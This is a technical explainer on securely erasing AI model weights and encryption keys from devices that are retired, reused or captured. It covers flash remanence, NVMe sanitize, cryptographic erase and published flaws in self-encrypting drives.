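# Secure erasure of AI model weights and protected memory when a device is tampered with or retired

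## What has to be erased, and when

Training produces the numbers, called *weights*, that make up most of an AI model. A computer needs the weights and the architecture (the plan of the calculations) to run the model. Any device that runs a model therefore holds at least one copy of the weights, and usually several, along with the cryptographic keys that protect them. Secure erasure means making all of these copies unrecoverable when the owner retires the device, gives it to someone else, or loses control of it to an attacker.

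Methods for secure erasure are older than AI. Companies have long wiped disks before selling them, and banks and armed forces keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, sealed units that can destroy the keys when someone opens the case. AI model weights are unusually large secrets and unusually expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on weight theft by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is much cheaper, with RAND putting the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

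### The copies inside one device

Take a model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each. The weights fill 140 GB, and later calculations use the same example.

On a carefully run device, those 140 GB are stored as an encrypted file in flash, the permanent memory of a solid-state drive. The processor has to decrypt the file to use it. Techniques for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for AI at full scale and speed, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. So while a model runs, a readable copy of its weights exists somewhere in the machine.

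The number of readable copies depends on the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic build theirs around a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor and memory that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. In one arrangement, only the accelerator (the chip, usually a GPU, that does the model's arithmetic) can obtain the decryption key. The host computer passes along encrypted data it cannot read, so the readable weights exist only in the accelerator's memory. In another, a protected program on the host's main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, which decrypts them again, so readable weights exist in both the host's memory and the accelerator's. Accelerators without such protection receive the weights unencrypted from the host.

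Accelerators store the weights of large models in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM mounted beside the processor. If each accelerator has 80 GB of HBM, the example model needs at least two accelerators, each holding part of the weights. Some chips instead keep weights in SRAM, a faster memory on the chip itself. DRAM and SRAM need power to keep their contents, but the contents do not disappear immediately when power is lost. *Remanence* is the physical trace that data leaves in a memory after erasure or loss of power.

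Then there are the by-products, which are easier to forget:

- A compiled engine is a second file in which software has rearranged the weights to suit one type of accelerator. For the purposes of theft it is another full copy.
- The operating system keeps recently read files in a cache in host memory. When memory runs short it may move some of the contents to a swap file on the drive, and readable weights can return to flash that way.
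- A crash dump writes the contents of memory to the drive so that engineers can study a fault.
- Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a customer has trained on top of the main model. They may have a different owner, who may want them gone at a different time.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps, a debugging feature, can bypass the protected boundary on an accelerator, and that an insecure backup can defeat the confidentiality of the weights altogether.

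The inventory should also list where the keys are held. Commonly, one key encrypts the weights and a second key, often on a separate key management server, encrypts the first. While the device is decrypting the model, the key to the weights is also in its memory. An erasure plan that covers only the file on the drive misses most of the places that hold weights or keys.

### What counts as erased

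The usual vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) define *sanitisation* as a process that makes access to the data on a medium infeasible for a given level of effort. An owner therefore has to decide whose effort to plan for before calling anything erased. Cyber Compliance Watch, a website that summarises such rules, describes the aim as infeasibility regardless of effort, which is a stronger standard than NIST's.

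NIST sorts sanitisation into three strengths. *Clearing* protects data against ordinary recovery, typically by overwriting all the storage a user can reach. *Purging* protects it against recovery in a laboratory. Techniques include commands that erase whole blocks of flash, and cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of a key needed to decrypt it. *Destroying* ruins the medium, for instance by shredding or burning it. This also ends the hardware's resale value, which is costly when the medium is soldered to an AI accelerator.

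Two more terms describe what is being erased. *Zeroisation* is the erasure of keys and other secrets inside a security module so that nobody can recover them. *Selective erasure* removes one model, key or memory region and leaves the rest of the device usable.

The current guidelines are NIST Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, by Chandramouli of NIST and Hibbard of Samsung Semiconductor. NIST released the final text on 26 September 2025 to replace the December 2014 edition. The older edition helped readers make hands-on decisions, with tables of techniques for particular types of device. Revision 2 instead explains how organisations can set up a sanitisation programme, and it also discusses how far to trust a vendor's implementation of clear and purge. It drops the technical detail, except on cryptographic erase, and refers readers to IEEE 2883 (an engineering standard for sanitising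 storage), to specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or to another standard that the organisation has approved.

For zeroising keys, NIST now refers to ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard for cryptographic modules. The revision lets owners use more types of key for cryptographic erase and clarifies when keys managed outside the device are acceptable. The second change matters for AI servers because wiping the device's copy of a key does not make the file unreadable to anyone who can still get the key from a key management server.

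BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, interprets Revision 2 as treating volatile memory, such as RAM, as storage media. Under that interpretation, the memory a model runs in falls under the same programme as the drives. However, the guidelines contain no specific instructions for HBM, so an operator has to work out what to do from other standards or from the manufacturer.

### Retirement, reuse and capture

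Three kinds of event call for erasure, and they differ in what the defender can count on.

| Event | Who holds the device | Power | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement | The owner, until a buyer or disposal firm collects it | On, whenever the owner wants | Hours or days |
| Reuse by another party | The operator, with the next user waiting | On throughout | Seconds to minutes |
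| Tampering or capture | The attacker, or soon to be | The attacker can cut it | Perhaps a fraction of a second |

At retirement, the owner can run slow procedures, check the result and repeat them. The hard part is erasing everything, because a server may contain drives that nobody listed, and a broken drive may no longer accept an erase command while its memory chips still hold data.

Cloud operators routinely run different customers' jobs on the same accelerator, one after another. They cannot shred the hardware between customers, so they rely on *scrubbing*, or overwriting memory before releasing it. RAND proposes five levels of security for weights, from SL1 to SL5, and at SL3 it avoids much of this problem by keeping devices that store weights separate from other organisations' work. That rule is sensible for a company guarding its most valuable model, but less helpful to the many customers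 who rent accelerators by the hour.

When attackers take equipment by force, staff can't be expected to start a wiping program. RAND describes a data centre in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Overwriting the example model at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, and an attacker who can reach the power cable can cut the power before it finishes. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. This difference in size is the main reason that *tamper response*, the automatic action of a device whose sensors report an attack, usually destroys keys.

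Devices on somebody else's premises are the least protected. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* covers models in factories, vehicles, hospitals and shops, where attackers may have physical access to the hardware. It distinguishes between theft at rest, which targets stored files and keys, and theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the weights in readable form. A disconnected device cannot rely on live revocation, so it has to do its own checking. Microsoft proposes releasing weights and keys only to a device that gives evidence of its state through *attestation*, a signed statement checkable against the manufacturer's certificates, and treating each release as a lease that the device must renew.

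A lease limits how long a captured device can keep obtaining keys, but it does not by itself remove the weights already in memory. Firmware must erase them when the lease expires, which works only if the firmware is still running and has not been tampered with. Remote deactivation of lost or stolen devices, which RAND includes at SL2, is similarly limited because it works only if the device reconnects to the network, which a competent thief will prevent.

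### Who might try to recover the weights

The weakest adversary is someone who buys a used server and looks at the drive. RAND calls storage devices thrown away without being wiped an "easy and low-risk opportunity", since the attacker does not have to break into anything. Careful clearing stops a buyer who has only ordinary software, but it may not stop a specialist recovery firm or a criminal group willing to pay one.

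RAND divides attackers into five classes by operational capacity: amateurs (OC1); professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2); crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3); standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (OC4); and the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5). The scale covers theft of weights by any route, including over networks, so its classes do not correspond neatly to clear, purge and destroy. Insiders in OC3 deserve particular attention when a device is retired, because a technician taking drives to the shredder could steal one intact and would need no laboratory to recover its data.

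The most capable attackers are state laboratories. RAND describes physical attacks on protected hardware that include drilling, acid, electromagnetic probing, abnormal clock signals and freezing memory chips to preserve their contents. It thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop this expertise, but that skilled state actors can reach it. The experts RAND consulted differed widely about physical attacks, and they agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones.

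RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element, though RAND notes that the collection may define "physical" differently. This is a reason to take physical access seriously, but the figure covers all kinds of data and doesn't measure how often anyone has recovered weights from a discarded machine.

### How weights differ from other secrets

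Size is the obvious difference, and it mostly makes erasure harder, because there is more to overwrite and there are more places where a piece can survive. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because moving so much data over a network takes time and attracts notice. One of its suggested safeguards limits the output of a server that stores weights to less than 1 percent of their size per year, or less than 1.4 GB for the 140 GB example model. Neither the size nor the limit helps once an attacker has the hardware, because a drive holding 140 GB fits in a pocket and the network limits no longer apply to it.

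Weights also stay the same for months. A company can change a stolen password so that the old one no longer works, but a stolen copy of a model keeps working however many new versions the company trains. Because the weights don't change, a device may also hold the same values in the same memory cells for a long time, which can leave an *imprint*, a lasting change in the cells.

Finally, a damaged copy of the weights may still be useful. A key with several unknown bits is useless until someone finds them, but RAND notes that models perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the example model to 35 GB. RAND adds that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in some mixture-of-experts models, which divide their weights among specialised parts. For setting limits on data leaving a server, it advises defenders to assume that a model's effective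 size is at most a tenth of its real size. This figure is a safety margin, not a measurement. Erasing 90 percent of the example model would still leave 14 GB, the amount that a defender following this rule would treat as the whole model.

RAND points out that once a developer has published a model, securing individual copies of it no longer has any value. The owner of a device running an unmodified public model can therefore skip erasing the weights and focus on adapters, credentials and user data.

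Retiring a device is different from deleting a model. When a company retires a server, the model normally lives on elsewhere, and the company only has to make sure that nothing recoverable remains on that machine. Erasing too much does little harm, because the company can load the model again onto another server. Deleting a model means finding every copy in the organisation, including backups and files left over from training. RAND warns that researchers may have made untracked copies on internal servers, and it wants organisations to search for such copies or prevent them.

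### What guidance on weights says about disposal

RAND covers disposal in less detail than theft. At SL2 it asks for work papers to be shredded. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for US government contractors that requires media to be sanitised before disposal or reuse. At SL5 RAND wants information leaving an isolated network to travel on encrypted devices that are easy to destroy and can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. It also rules out any way to recover keys, so losing a key means losing the data permanently. RAND wrote this rule for access control, but cryptographic erase also depends on keys being unrecoverable. None of the measures in RAND's summary tables for the five levels specifically covers retiring the drives, servers or accelerators that held the weights.

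Later guidance has done little to fill the gap. The deployment part of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for weights, all concerning access, encryption or storage on secure servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closer. They say that a company that finishes training a model outside a protected environment should destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has prepared the encrypted version, because the leftover copy may be easier to steal than the one in service. Verity Systems' *New NSA-Led AI Report Recommends Secure Data Erasure for Retired Storage Devices* describes joint advice, led by the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, on protecting the data used to develop and operate AI systems. That advice concerns storage devices, but the readable copy of a running model is in working memory.

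## Erasing flash and other permanent memory directly

If the model file on the drive is encrypted, destroying the key makes the file unreadable. If it isn't, or if unencrypted weights reached the drive through a swap file or a crash dump, the owner has to erase the memory cells themselves.

### Why flash keeps old copies

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that can hold electrons for years. Trapped electrons raise the cell's threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct. To read a one-bit cell, the chip applies a reference voltage between the two possible threshold levels. An empty cell conducts and reads as 1, while a charged cell does not and reads as 0. Cells that store three or four bits divide the same voltage range into eight or sixteen levels.

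A flash chip reads and writes cells in pages, typically 16 kB in current chips, but can only erase them in blocks of hundreds of pages or more. Writing adds electrons to cells, and erasing removes electrons from the whole block at once. To change one page in place, a drive would have to copy the rest of the block elsewhere, erase the block and write everything back. Erasing is also slow and gradually wears out the cells.

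Drives avoid this work with a flash translation layer, firmware that maps the addresses used by the host computer to physical pages. When the host overwrites a file, the firmware writes the new data to empty pages, updates the map and marks the old pages invalid. The old data stays in place until garbage collection, when the firmware copies any valid pages out of a block and erases the block.

Even a file that nobody edits can end up in several places. Garbage collection makes a second copy, and the first remains until the firmware erases the old block, which it may not do for some time (Ahn and Lee, *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory*, 2019). Wei, Grupp and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and read the chips directly. They found up to 16 stale copies of some files (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, 2011).

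Drives have room for these copies because they contain more flash than they offer to the host. For example, a drive sold as 960 GB might contain 1,024 GiB of raw flash, which is 1,099.5 GB. The host can't reach 139.5 GB of that at any moment, which is nearly enough for a full copy of the 140 GB example model. Part of this spare area holds the firmware's own tables and replacements for worn-out blocks, so it would rarely contain a complete model. But a host that has overwritten every address available to it still can't check what remains in the other 139.5 GB. The example drive has 14.5 percent more flash than its advertised capacity, which is within the range of 6 to 25 percent for the drives that Wei and colleagues tested.

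Blocks that the firmware has retired as unreliable may also still hold the last data written to them. Ahn and Lee argue in *Security of IoT Device* (2022) that an attacker who controls the drive's firmware could change the map and read these blocks without removing a chip, perhaps even over a network.

### What each command reaches

The operations that people call "erasing" a drive differ greatly in how far they reach.

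| Operation | What it acts on | What it can leave behind | If power fails midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | The file system's record of the file | All of the data | The data remains either way |
| Trim | The drive's map of addresses in use | The data, until garbage collection | The drive may not have erased anything yet |
| Overwriting from the host | Every address the host can see | Spare area, retired blocks | The rest stays intact, and the owner has to restart |
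| Drive format with secure erase | User data in the selected part of the drive | Other parts of the drive, and anything the firmware misses | The owner should issue the command again |
| Sanitize, overwrite | Everywhere user data may be, including spare area and caches | Blocks too damaged to write | The drive resumes when power returns |
| Sanitize, block erase | The same places | Blocks too damaged to erase, faint physical traces | The drive resumes when power returns |

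Trim is the easiest of these to mistake for erasure. After deleting a file, the operating system uses it to tell the drive which addresses are no longer in use. The host may then read zeros at those addresses while the old pages still hold data. Wei and colleagues say that trim has no reliable effect on data security. According to *Security of IoT Device*, manufacturers prefer to erase blocks infrequently because each erase uses power and shortens the life of the flash. If the owner unplugs a drive soon after trimming it, the firmware may not have had time to erase anything.

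An operating system's quick format writes a new, empty file system but leaves the model's data in place. NVMe, the interface that most current solid-state drives use, has a separate format command with an optional secure-erase setting. One NVMe drive can appear to the host as several disks, called namespaces, and the command may apply to only one of them. An owner who formats the namespace that held the model file could miss the one that held the swap file.

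Sanitize is the NVMe command intended for retiring a drive. The specification requires it to cover every location where user data may be, including caches. It can overwrite the data, erase the flash blocks or perform a cryptographic erase. For flash, block erase is usually preferable to overwriting, which takes longer and adds wear. The host cannot cancel a sanitize operation once it starts, and after a power cut the drive must resume it before accepting normal reads and writes again. This protects against someone who cuts the power and later reconnects the drive, but not against someone who removes the flash chips from the board, because the erasure can only resume under the drive's own controller.

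### Whether the commands work

A drive can report a successful erasure without having erased anything. To test for this, Wei and colleagues filled drives with a recognisable 88-byte pattern, repeated five times in every 512-byte sector. They wrote it several times so it would also reach the spare area. Then they issued the erase command, dismantled the drives and searched the chips for the pattern. Their reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler one would cost $200 and require only moderate technical skill.

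The team collected twelve drives, including three USB devices. Eight reported support for the erase command in ATA, an older drive interface. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the team could not verify the result. Of the other seven, four erased reliably. Two had a bug that made the command erase only the first sector unless the firmware had recently restarted, though they reported the failure. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and the team could still open its file system.

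These drives are about fifteen years old, and none of them supported the sanitize command's block erase, which was then only a draft, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current products. But the result shows that an owner can't rely on a drive's own success message. Reading the drive back through the host would have exposed the worst failure, but not data left in the spare area.

Overwriting the whole drive twice removed everything on most of the eight drives where Wei and colleagues could check the result. One drive still held about 1 GB, or 1 percent of its data, after twenty passes. On another, a commercial four-pass program left a single pattern behind when the team had first filled the drive in random order. A drive's history can therefore affect the outcome, and the owner of a used server seldom knows it. The team also tried degaussing, which destroys hard disks with a strong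 magnetic field. All seven flash chips they degaussed kept their data, as expected, since flash memory doesn't store data magnetically.

Evidence from the second-hand market suggests that many sellers do not erase drives properly. *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory* (Buddhanoy, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, cites a Blancco Technology Group report that 42 percent of used solid-state drives sold on eBay held recoverable data despite being labelled as sanitised. Blancco sells erasure software, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. The thesis also cites a forensic study of 614 supposedly new USB flash drives, more than 12 percent of which contained recoverable data from earlier users.

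Someone who reads a bare chip usually finds the data scrambled, because the chip or its controller mixes it with a fixed pseudo-random sequence to even out the charge in neighbouring cells. This scrambling offers little protection. *Descrambling the Scrambler* describes extracting the sequences from commercial chips. They typically repeated every 16 to 64 bytes and were the same on every chip with the same part number. An attacker could therefore buy a matching chip, work out its sequence, and use it to unscramble the data on a stolen one.

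### Erasing one file and keeping the rest

An operator may want to remove one customer's adapter, or one model out of several, from a drive that stays in service. This is harder than wiping the whole drive because the file's pages share blocks with data the operator wants to keep, and the host cannot address stale copies of the file.

Wei and colleagues tested 13 published overwriting protocols on 1 GB files, and none removed the file in every case. In their worst cases on solid-state drives, the protocols left between 4.1 and 75.7 percent of the file. Ordinary deletion left up to 91.3 percent. The team then deleted files and overwrote all the free space 100 times, but 79 to 87 percent of the deleted data remained on the drive they used. They also tried defragmenting the drive, which moves files around, to make it reuse more of its flash. This changed the result by about one percentage point.

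Even in their worst runs, most of the protocols left less than a tenth of the file on solid-state drives, which is below the share that RAND's cautious rule would treat as a whole model. This provides little reassurance, because the figures are lower bounds. The team tested several protocols on each drive to save hardware, so one protocol could overwrite what another had left. The fractions also may not hold for a 140 GB model, which takes up far more of a drive than a 1 GB file does.

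Wei and colleagues proposed a remedy that flash researchers call scrubbing, used here in the narrower sense of writing zeros over a single page in place. Flash can do this without an erase because turning the remaining 1s into 0s only adds electrons. On chips with one bit per cell, scrubbing caused no errors elsewhere. On chips with two bits per cell, each cell belongs to two pages, so scrubbing one page always destroyed the data in its partner, and the firmware would have to move that data first. Scrubbing could also cause errors in other pages of the block. Of the nine two-bit chips, three showed no such errors, five began to show them after between 2 and 46 scrubs, and one had errors before any scrubbing.

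When a block reaches its scrub limit, the drive must copy out the good data and erase the whole block. In the team's simulation of a drive that scrubbed every old page immediately, a limit of 16 scrubs per block made operations 6.4 times slower on average, and a limit of 64 made them about two times slower. The team also designed a version that scrubs only on request, which doesn't slow normal use. The firmware searches every block for old copies of the data at the requested addresses and scrubs those pages.

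Modern flash stacks its cells in many layers, which makes scrubbing riskier for neighbouring data. The voltage used to overwrite one page can push charge into other pages on the same layer. *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash* (Buddhanoy, Milenkovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PULSE, which limits the damage by stopping the write early. In Buddhanoy's thesis, a full overwrite on one 64-layer chip with three bits per cell took 1.95 milliseconds, while PULSE reached 90 percent of the full effect in 1.37 milliseconds. PULSE protects neighbouring data but erases the target page less thoroughly, and according to Buddhanoy it still causes noticeable errors in three-bit flash.

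Other researchers have tried to reduce the overhead. *Instant Data Sanitization on Multi-Level-Cell NAND Flash Memory* (Raquibuzzaman, Buddhanoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for two-bit cells, tested on commercial chips, that spares the valid data in shared pages. Ahn and Lee suggest raising cells to a higher charge level chosen at random, which is possible because few cells are already at the top level. Such partial changes must corrupt enough bits that the drive's error correction cannot repair the page. Liu and Aghaei Khouzani (2017) combine block erasure with encryption, choosing whichever has less overhead for each piece of stale data. They report 71 percent less overhead than with erasure alone and 37 percent less than with encryption alone.

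All of these methods depend on the firmware, which the owner of a commercial drive normally can't change. Some chips also don't allow a block to be overwritten once it is full. An operator who expects to delete one model and keep the others should therefore give that model its own drive or its own encryption key from the start.

### Traces in cells that read as empty

A flash cell stores a continuously variable amount of charge, which the chip reads as a 0 or a 1. Two cells that both read as 0 can hold slightly different amounts, and the difference may depend on what they stored before.

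Hasan and Ray (2020), in *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage*, showed that slow charge leakage undermines scrubbing. The original 0s in an old file have lost some charge, so they are weaker than the fresh 0s that scrubbing adds. Hasan and Ray stored a black-and-white picture in a chip, heated the chip to 120°C for three hours to imitate ageing, and scrubbed the pages. They then started an erase, which empties the weaker cells first, and interrupted it partway. They recovered 77.54 percent of the bits correctly on a Toshiba chip and 53.72 percent on a Micron chip, where the result was only slightly better than guessing, which would get about half right. The attack failed on two other chips because the equipment could not interrupt the erase early enough. They say that those chips would need a faster interface, so the failure doesn't prove that the chips are safe.

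One proposed defence is to charge the empty cells only to the level that the previously charged cells have leaked down to. A picture recovered after this treatment was hard to identify. However, the firmware would need to know when it wrote each page and how quickly that type of chip leaks.

Until recently a full block erase seemed to settle the matter, since it removes the charge instead of adding more. Buddhanoy's thesis, which Ray supervised, challenges this. The attacker in its experiments has removed the chip from a discarded device and can use its standard low-level commands. Buddhanoy stored a picture using one bit per cell, aged the chip with heat and erased the block. To bring out the traces, she filled the page with zeros, heated the chip again and read it at shifted reference voltages. The results depended on the type of flash:

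| Chip | Wear before the test | Bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 176-layer, charge-trap | 1 write-erase cycle | 76.5% |
| 176-layer, charge-trap | 30,000 cycles | 78.0% |
| 64-layer, charge-trap | 1 cycle | 62.4% |
| 64-layer, charge-trap | 30,000 cycles (end of life) | 68.6% |
| 64-layer, floating-gate | 3,000 cycles (end of life) | 70.4% |

Flash chips store electrons in either a charge-trap layer or a floating-gate layer. A charge-trap layer runs continuously through the stack, so positive charges can drift sideways out of erased cells and leave a trace in places that a block erase does not clear. In worn floating-gate chips, the stored data affects how defects in the insulation heal. This leaves a true imprint, which in one demonstration survived five further rounds of erasing and writing random data.

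The ageing matters for weights, which often stay in the same cells for months. Buddhanoy estimates that half an hour at 120°C, the treatment the charge-trap chips in the table received, is equivalent to about nine months at room temperature. Longer heating raised recovery on the 176-layer chip to about 80 percent. But even four days at room temperature left about 70 percent of the bits recoverable, against a baseline of 54 percent for the picture used in that test, and faint remnants of the picture appeared after about three hours. In some layers the picture was visible even without the second heating, so an attacker might not need to remove the chip.

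These percentages overstate the threat to model weights. A person can recognise a picture with a quarter of its pixels wrong, but errors at a similar rate do more harm to weights. In the example model each weight takes 16 bits. If each bit independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, fewer than 3 percent of the weights come out with all 16 correct. Weights with errors only in their least significant bits would still be close, so the copy would be heavily damaged but not worthless. Encryption makes the attack far harder. Drives usually encrypt in units of 128 bits, and a single wrong bit garbles the whole unit when someone decrypts it. At 80 percent accuracy, practically no unit would survive, even if the attacker had the key. Buddhanoy assumes unencrypted data throughout.

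The thesis demonstrates recovery after block erase only for flash storing one or two bits per cell, whereas large drives mostly use three or four. Many of those drives run part of their flash in one-bit mode as a fast buffer for incoming data, but a model file would not normally stay there for long. This work and the scrubbing attack both come from Ray's research group, and independent replication on complete drives would strengthen the evidence. For now, block erase is still a large improvement on overwriting from the host, and the remaining risk is mainly that an attacker with a laboratory could recover unencrypted weights.

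Buddhanoy substantially reduced the traces in charge-trap chips by filling the block with zeros, heating the chip and then erasing it. That may suit a recycler handling loose chips, but few owners would heat an assembled server board in an oven. Buddhanoy also suggests occasionally moving long-lived data to new blocks and filling the old ones with zeros. Firmware could do this, though it would add some wear.

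### Chips that store weights in other permanent memories

Some AI chips, mainly for small devices, keep the weights permanently beside the circuits that use them. They may use one of three newer kinds of memory:

- A resistive cell contains a thin insulating film. One voltage pulse forms a conducting filament through the film, and another breaks it, which resets the cell to high resistance.
- A phase-change cell contains an alloy that conducts well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. A short, strong pulse melts the alloy, which then cools too fast to crystallise. A longer, gentler pulse turns it back into crystal.
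- A magnetic cell has two magnetic layers with a thin barrier between them. Reversing the magnetisation of one layer changes the resistance.

Unlike flash, all three allow the chip to rewrite a cell in place without erasing a block. If the chip has no translation layer or spare rows, overwriting the array reaches the cells that held the weights. But if an attacker cuts the power before the overwrite finishes, the remaining rows keep their weights indefinitely, whereas SRAM would lose them within a limited time.

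Encryption is often unavailable as a backup to direct erasure. Some of these chips do their arithmetic inside the memory, passing currents through cells whose resistances represent the weights. The weights must therefore be stored unencrypted, so there is no key to destroy and the owner depends on direct erasure.

There are physical reasons to expect two of these three memory types to keep traces of old data after a reset. Part of a broken filament can remain, and the resistance of a glassy phase-change cell drifts with the time since its last pulse. A magnetic cell settles into one of two directions, so it is less likely to keep a graded trace. The flash experiments did not test any of these memories, so their recovery rates do not apply here. The manufacturer could test a particular chip by resetting cells that had held different values and comparing their resistances. If an attacker with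 good equipment could still tell the groups apart, one reset would not be enough.

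## Erasing data by destroying its key

A cipher uses a key to turn readable data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. If a drive has only ever held ciphertext, destroying every copy of the key makes all of it unreadable at once. The amount of data makes no difference, since one short key can protect a small adapter or the whole 140 GB example model. An attacker with only the ciphertext would have to guess the key. Trying every possible 256-bit key would take a billion machines more than 10^51 years, even if each tried a billion keys a second.

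Cryptographic erase also covers the stale pages, retired blocks and spare area that an overwrite can miss, because they contain only ciphertext. But the owner has to account for every copy of the key, and most failures begin with a missed copy.

### The origin of the idea

*A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) describes a way for users to delete files from backup tapes. Many organisations kept old tapes permanently, sometimes off site, so to erase a file an operator would have had to mount every tape that held it. In the proposed system, the computer encrypts each file with a random key before writing it to tape. To delete the file from all the tapes, the computer destroys the key, and then even the owner cannot read the file. An ordinary encrypted file system did not give this protection, because a court could order the owner to hand over the key.

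Keys could also expire on a schedule. If a user gave a document a new key every month and had the system keep only the twelve most recent old ones, backups more than a year old would automatically become unreadable.

Backing up the keys was the difficult part. A disk crash could destroy the file of keys and make every tape useless, so the system had to copy that file to tape as well. But a readable copy on tape would preserve keys that users later revoked. Boneh and Lipton therefore generated a new master key at every backup, encrypted the key file with it, and kept the master key off the tape. The operator wrote the master key on paper or a floppy disk and destroyed the previous one, so nobody could open older key files. A revoked key still survived until the next backup, up to 24 hours later on a system with daily backups.

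Three months after the paper appeared, Tim May (1996), in the mailing-list thread *"Forward Privacy" for ISPs and Customers*, objected that keys are data too, so the scheme only moves the problem to other data. He expected many internet providers to keep backups of the disk that held the keys. The computer scientist Radia Perlman (2005), in *The Ephemerizer*, notes that copies of deleted data may survive on backups or in swap space. In her *File System Design with Assured Delete*, a third party manages the short-lived keys, because it is hard to keep keys reliably for a time and then destroy every copy.

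May's objection is a good one for backups, but a device that runs a model can largely avoid it. Boneh, Lipton and Perlman needed keys that would survive accidents, because losing a key meant losing the data. A server's copy of a model is replaceable, so the key inside the server's drive needs no backup.

The model file may have a second layer of encryption, with its own key on a key management server. Destroying that key makes the model unreadable on every machine that holds only the encrypted file, much as Boneh and Lipton intended for tapes. Destroying the drive's key erases the copies on that drive, along with swap files and crash dumps that the file's key never encrypted, but leaves the company's other copies intact. The drive's key is usually the better one to destroy when retiring a single server.

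### Conditions for a successful erase

*Encryption has to start with the first write.* If an owner turns on software encryption on a drive that already holds unencrypted weights, the old pages stay readable in the flash, and destroying the key does nothing to them. Self-encrypting drives avoid this by encrypting everything from the start with a media encryption key, even if the user never sets a password. Setting a password later changes how the drive protects the key but doesn't change the stored data.

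*The key has to be random.* If a drive's random number generator starts from only 40 unpredictable bits, it can produce only about 1.1 trillion different keys, however long each key is. A computer testing a billion keys a second would get through them in about 18 minutes. In *Self-encrypting deception*, a study of commercial drives, Meijer and van Gastel say that a drive has adequate sources of randomness, such as its temperature sensor and requests from the host, but that random number generators in embedded devices have had a number of problems.

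*No copy of the key may survive.* Flash drives spread writes across their cells to even out wear, and this can include writes of keys. If a drive first stores its media encryption key unprotected and encrypts it only when the user sets a password, the unprotected version may remain in an old page. A drive may also save its internal state to flash before a sleep mode cuts power to its memory. Meijer and van Gastel warn that an attacker could extract the key from this saved state unless the drive erases the state on waking.

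Erased flash can also keep faint traces of a key. The best recovery rate in Buddhanoy's experiments was about 80 percent of the bits. At that rate, one trace of a 256-bit key would contain about 51 wrong bits, and there are about 2^180 ways to choose which 51 to correct, far too many to search. With fifteen stale copies whose errors were independent, an attacker could take the majority value for each bit, leaving about one wrong bit on average, and find it almost immediately. This is a calculation, not a demonstrated attack, though Wei and colleagues did find some files with that many stale copies.

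*The destroyed key must not be recoverable with another key.* Drives usually store the media encryption key wrapped, or encrypted with another key. Destroying the wrapping key erases the data only if every stored copy of the media encryption key depends on it. Clearing the readable media encryption key from the controller's memory does not erase the data while a wrapped copy and its wrapping key both exist. A drive with several passwords may have a wrapped copy for each one, and an attacker needs to unwrap only one.

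*The cipher has to remain secure.* The ciphertext stays on the drive after the erase, and an attacker can keep it for decades. Boneh and Lipton recommended unusually long keys for this reason, and suggested applying the triple DES cipher twice to get a 224-bit key. Most self-encrypting drives now use XTS-AES, a form of the AES cipher. A 2025 revision of its standard, IEEE 1619, limits how much data a drive may encrypt with one key. Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues (2026), in *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, a webinar by the storage industry association SNIA, give the recommended limit as 1 TiB and the absolute limit as 256 TiB. They say that most self-encrypting drives may have to change. A large drive that follows the recommendation will need several media encryption keys, so its owner will have to destroy all of them or a key they all depend on.

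### Self-encrypting drives that failed to protect their keys

Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of drives that three manufacturers produced between 2014 and 2018. Together, these manufacturers made roughly 60 percent of the solid-state drives sold in that period. The researchers found that on many models, an attacker with a switched-off drive could recover all of the data without knowing the password or any other secret.

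The Crucial MX100, released in 2014, checked the user's password against a stored hash (a fingerprint of the correct password) and unlocked if they matched. The drive didn't use the password to decrypt the media encryption key, so it already held everything needed to read the data. After Meijer and van Gastel altered the password check in the controller's memory, the drive accepted any password. The MX100 also had a separate key for each range of addresses, but it encrypted them all with a single key, which removed most of the benefit of having several.

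The MX300, released in 2016, needed a password to decrypt its keys, but every valid password unlocked the same intermediate key, which opened all the protected ranges. When a user set up the drive with BitLocker, the encryption software in Windows, the firmware also stored the intermediate key in 18 other slots, encrypted with an empty password. An attacker able to run their own code on the drive could open any of these slots and recover the data, so an owner could not erase it by forgetting the password.

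By default, BitLocker left encryption to the drive if the drive advertised hardware encryption, so many users were relying on this hardware without knowing it.

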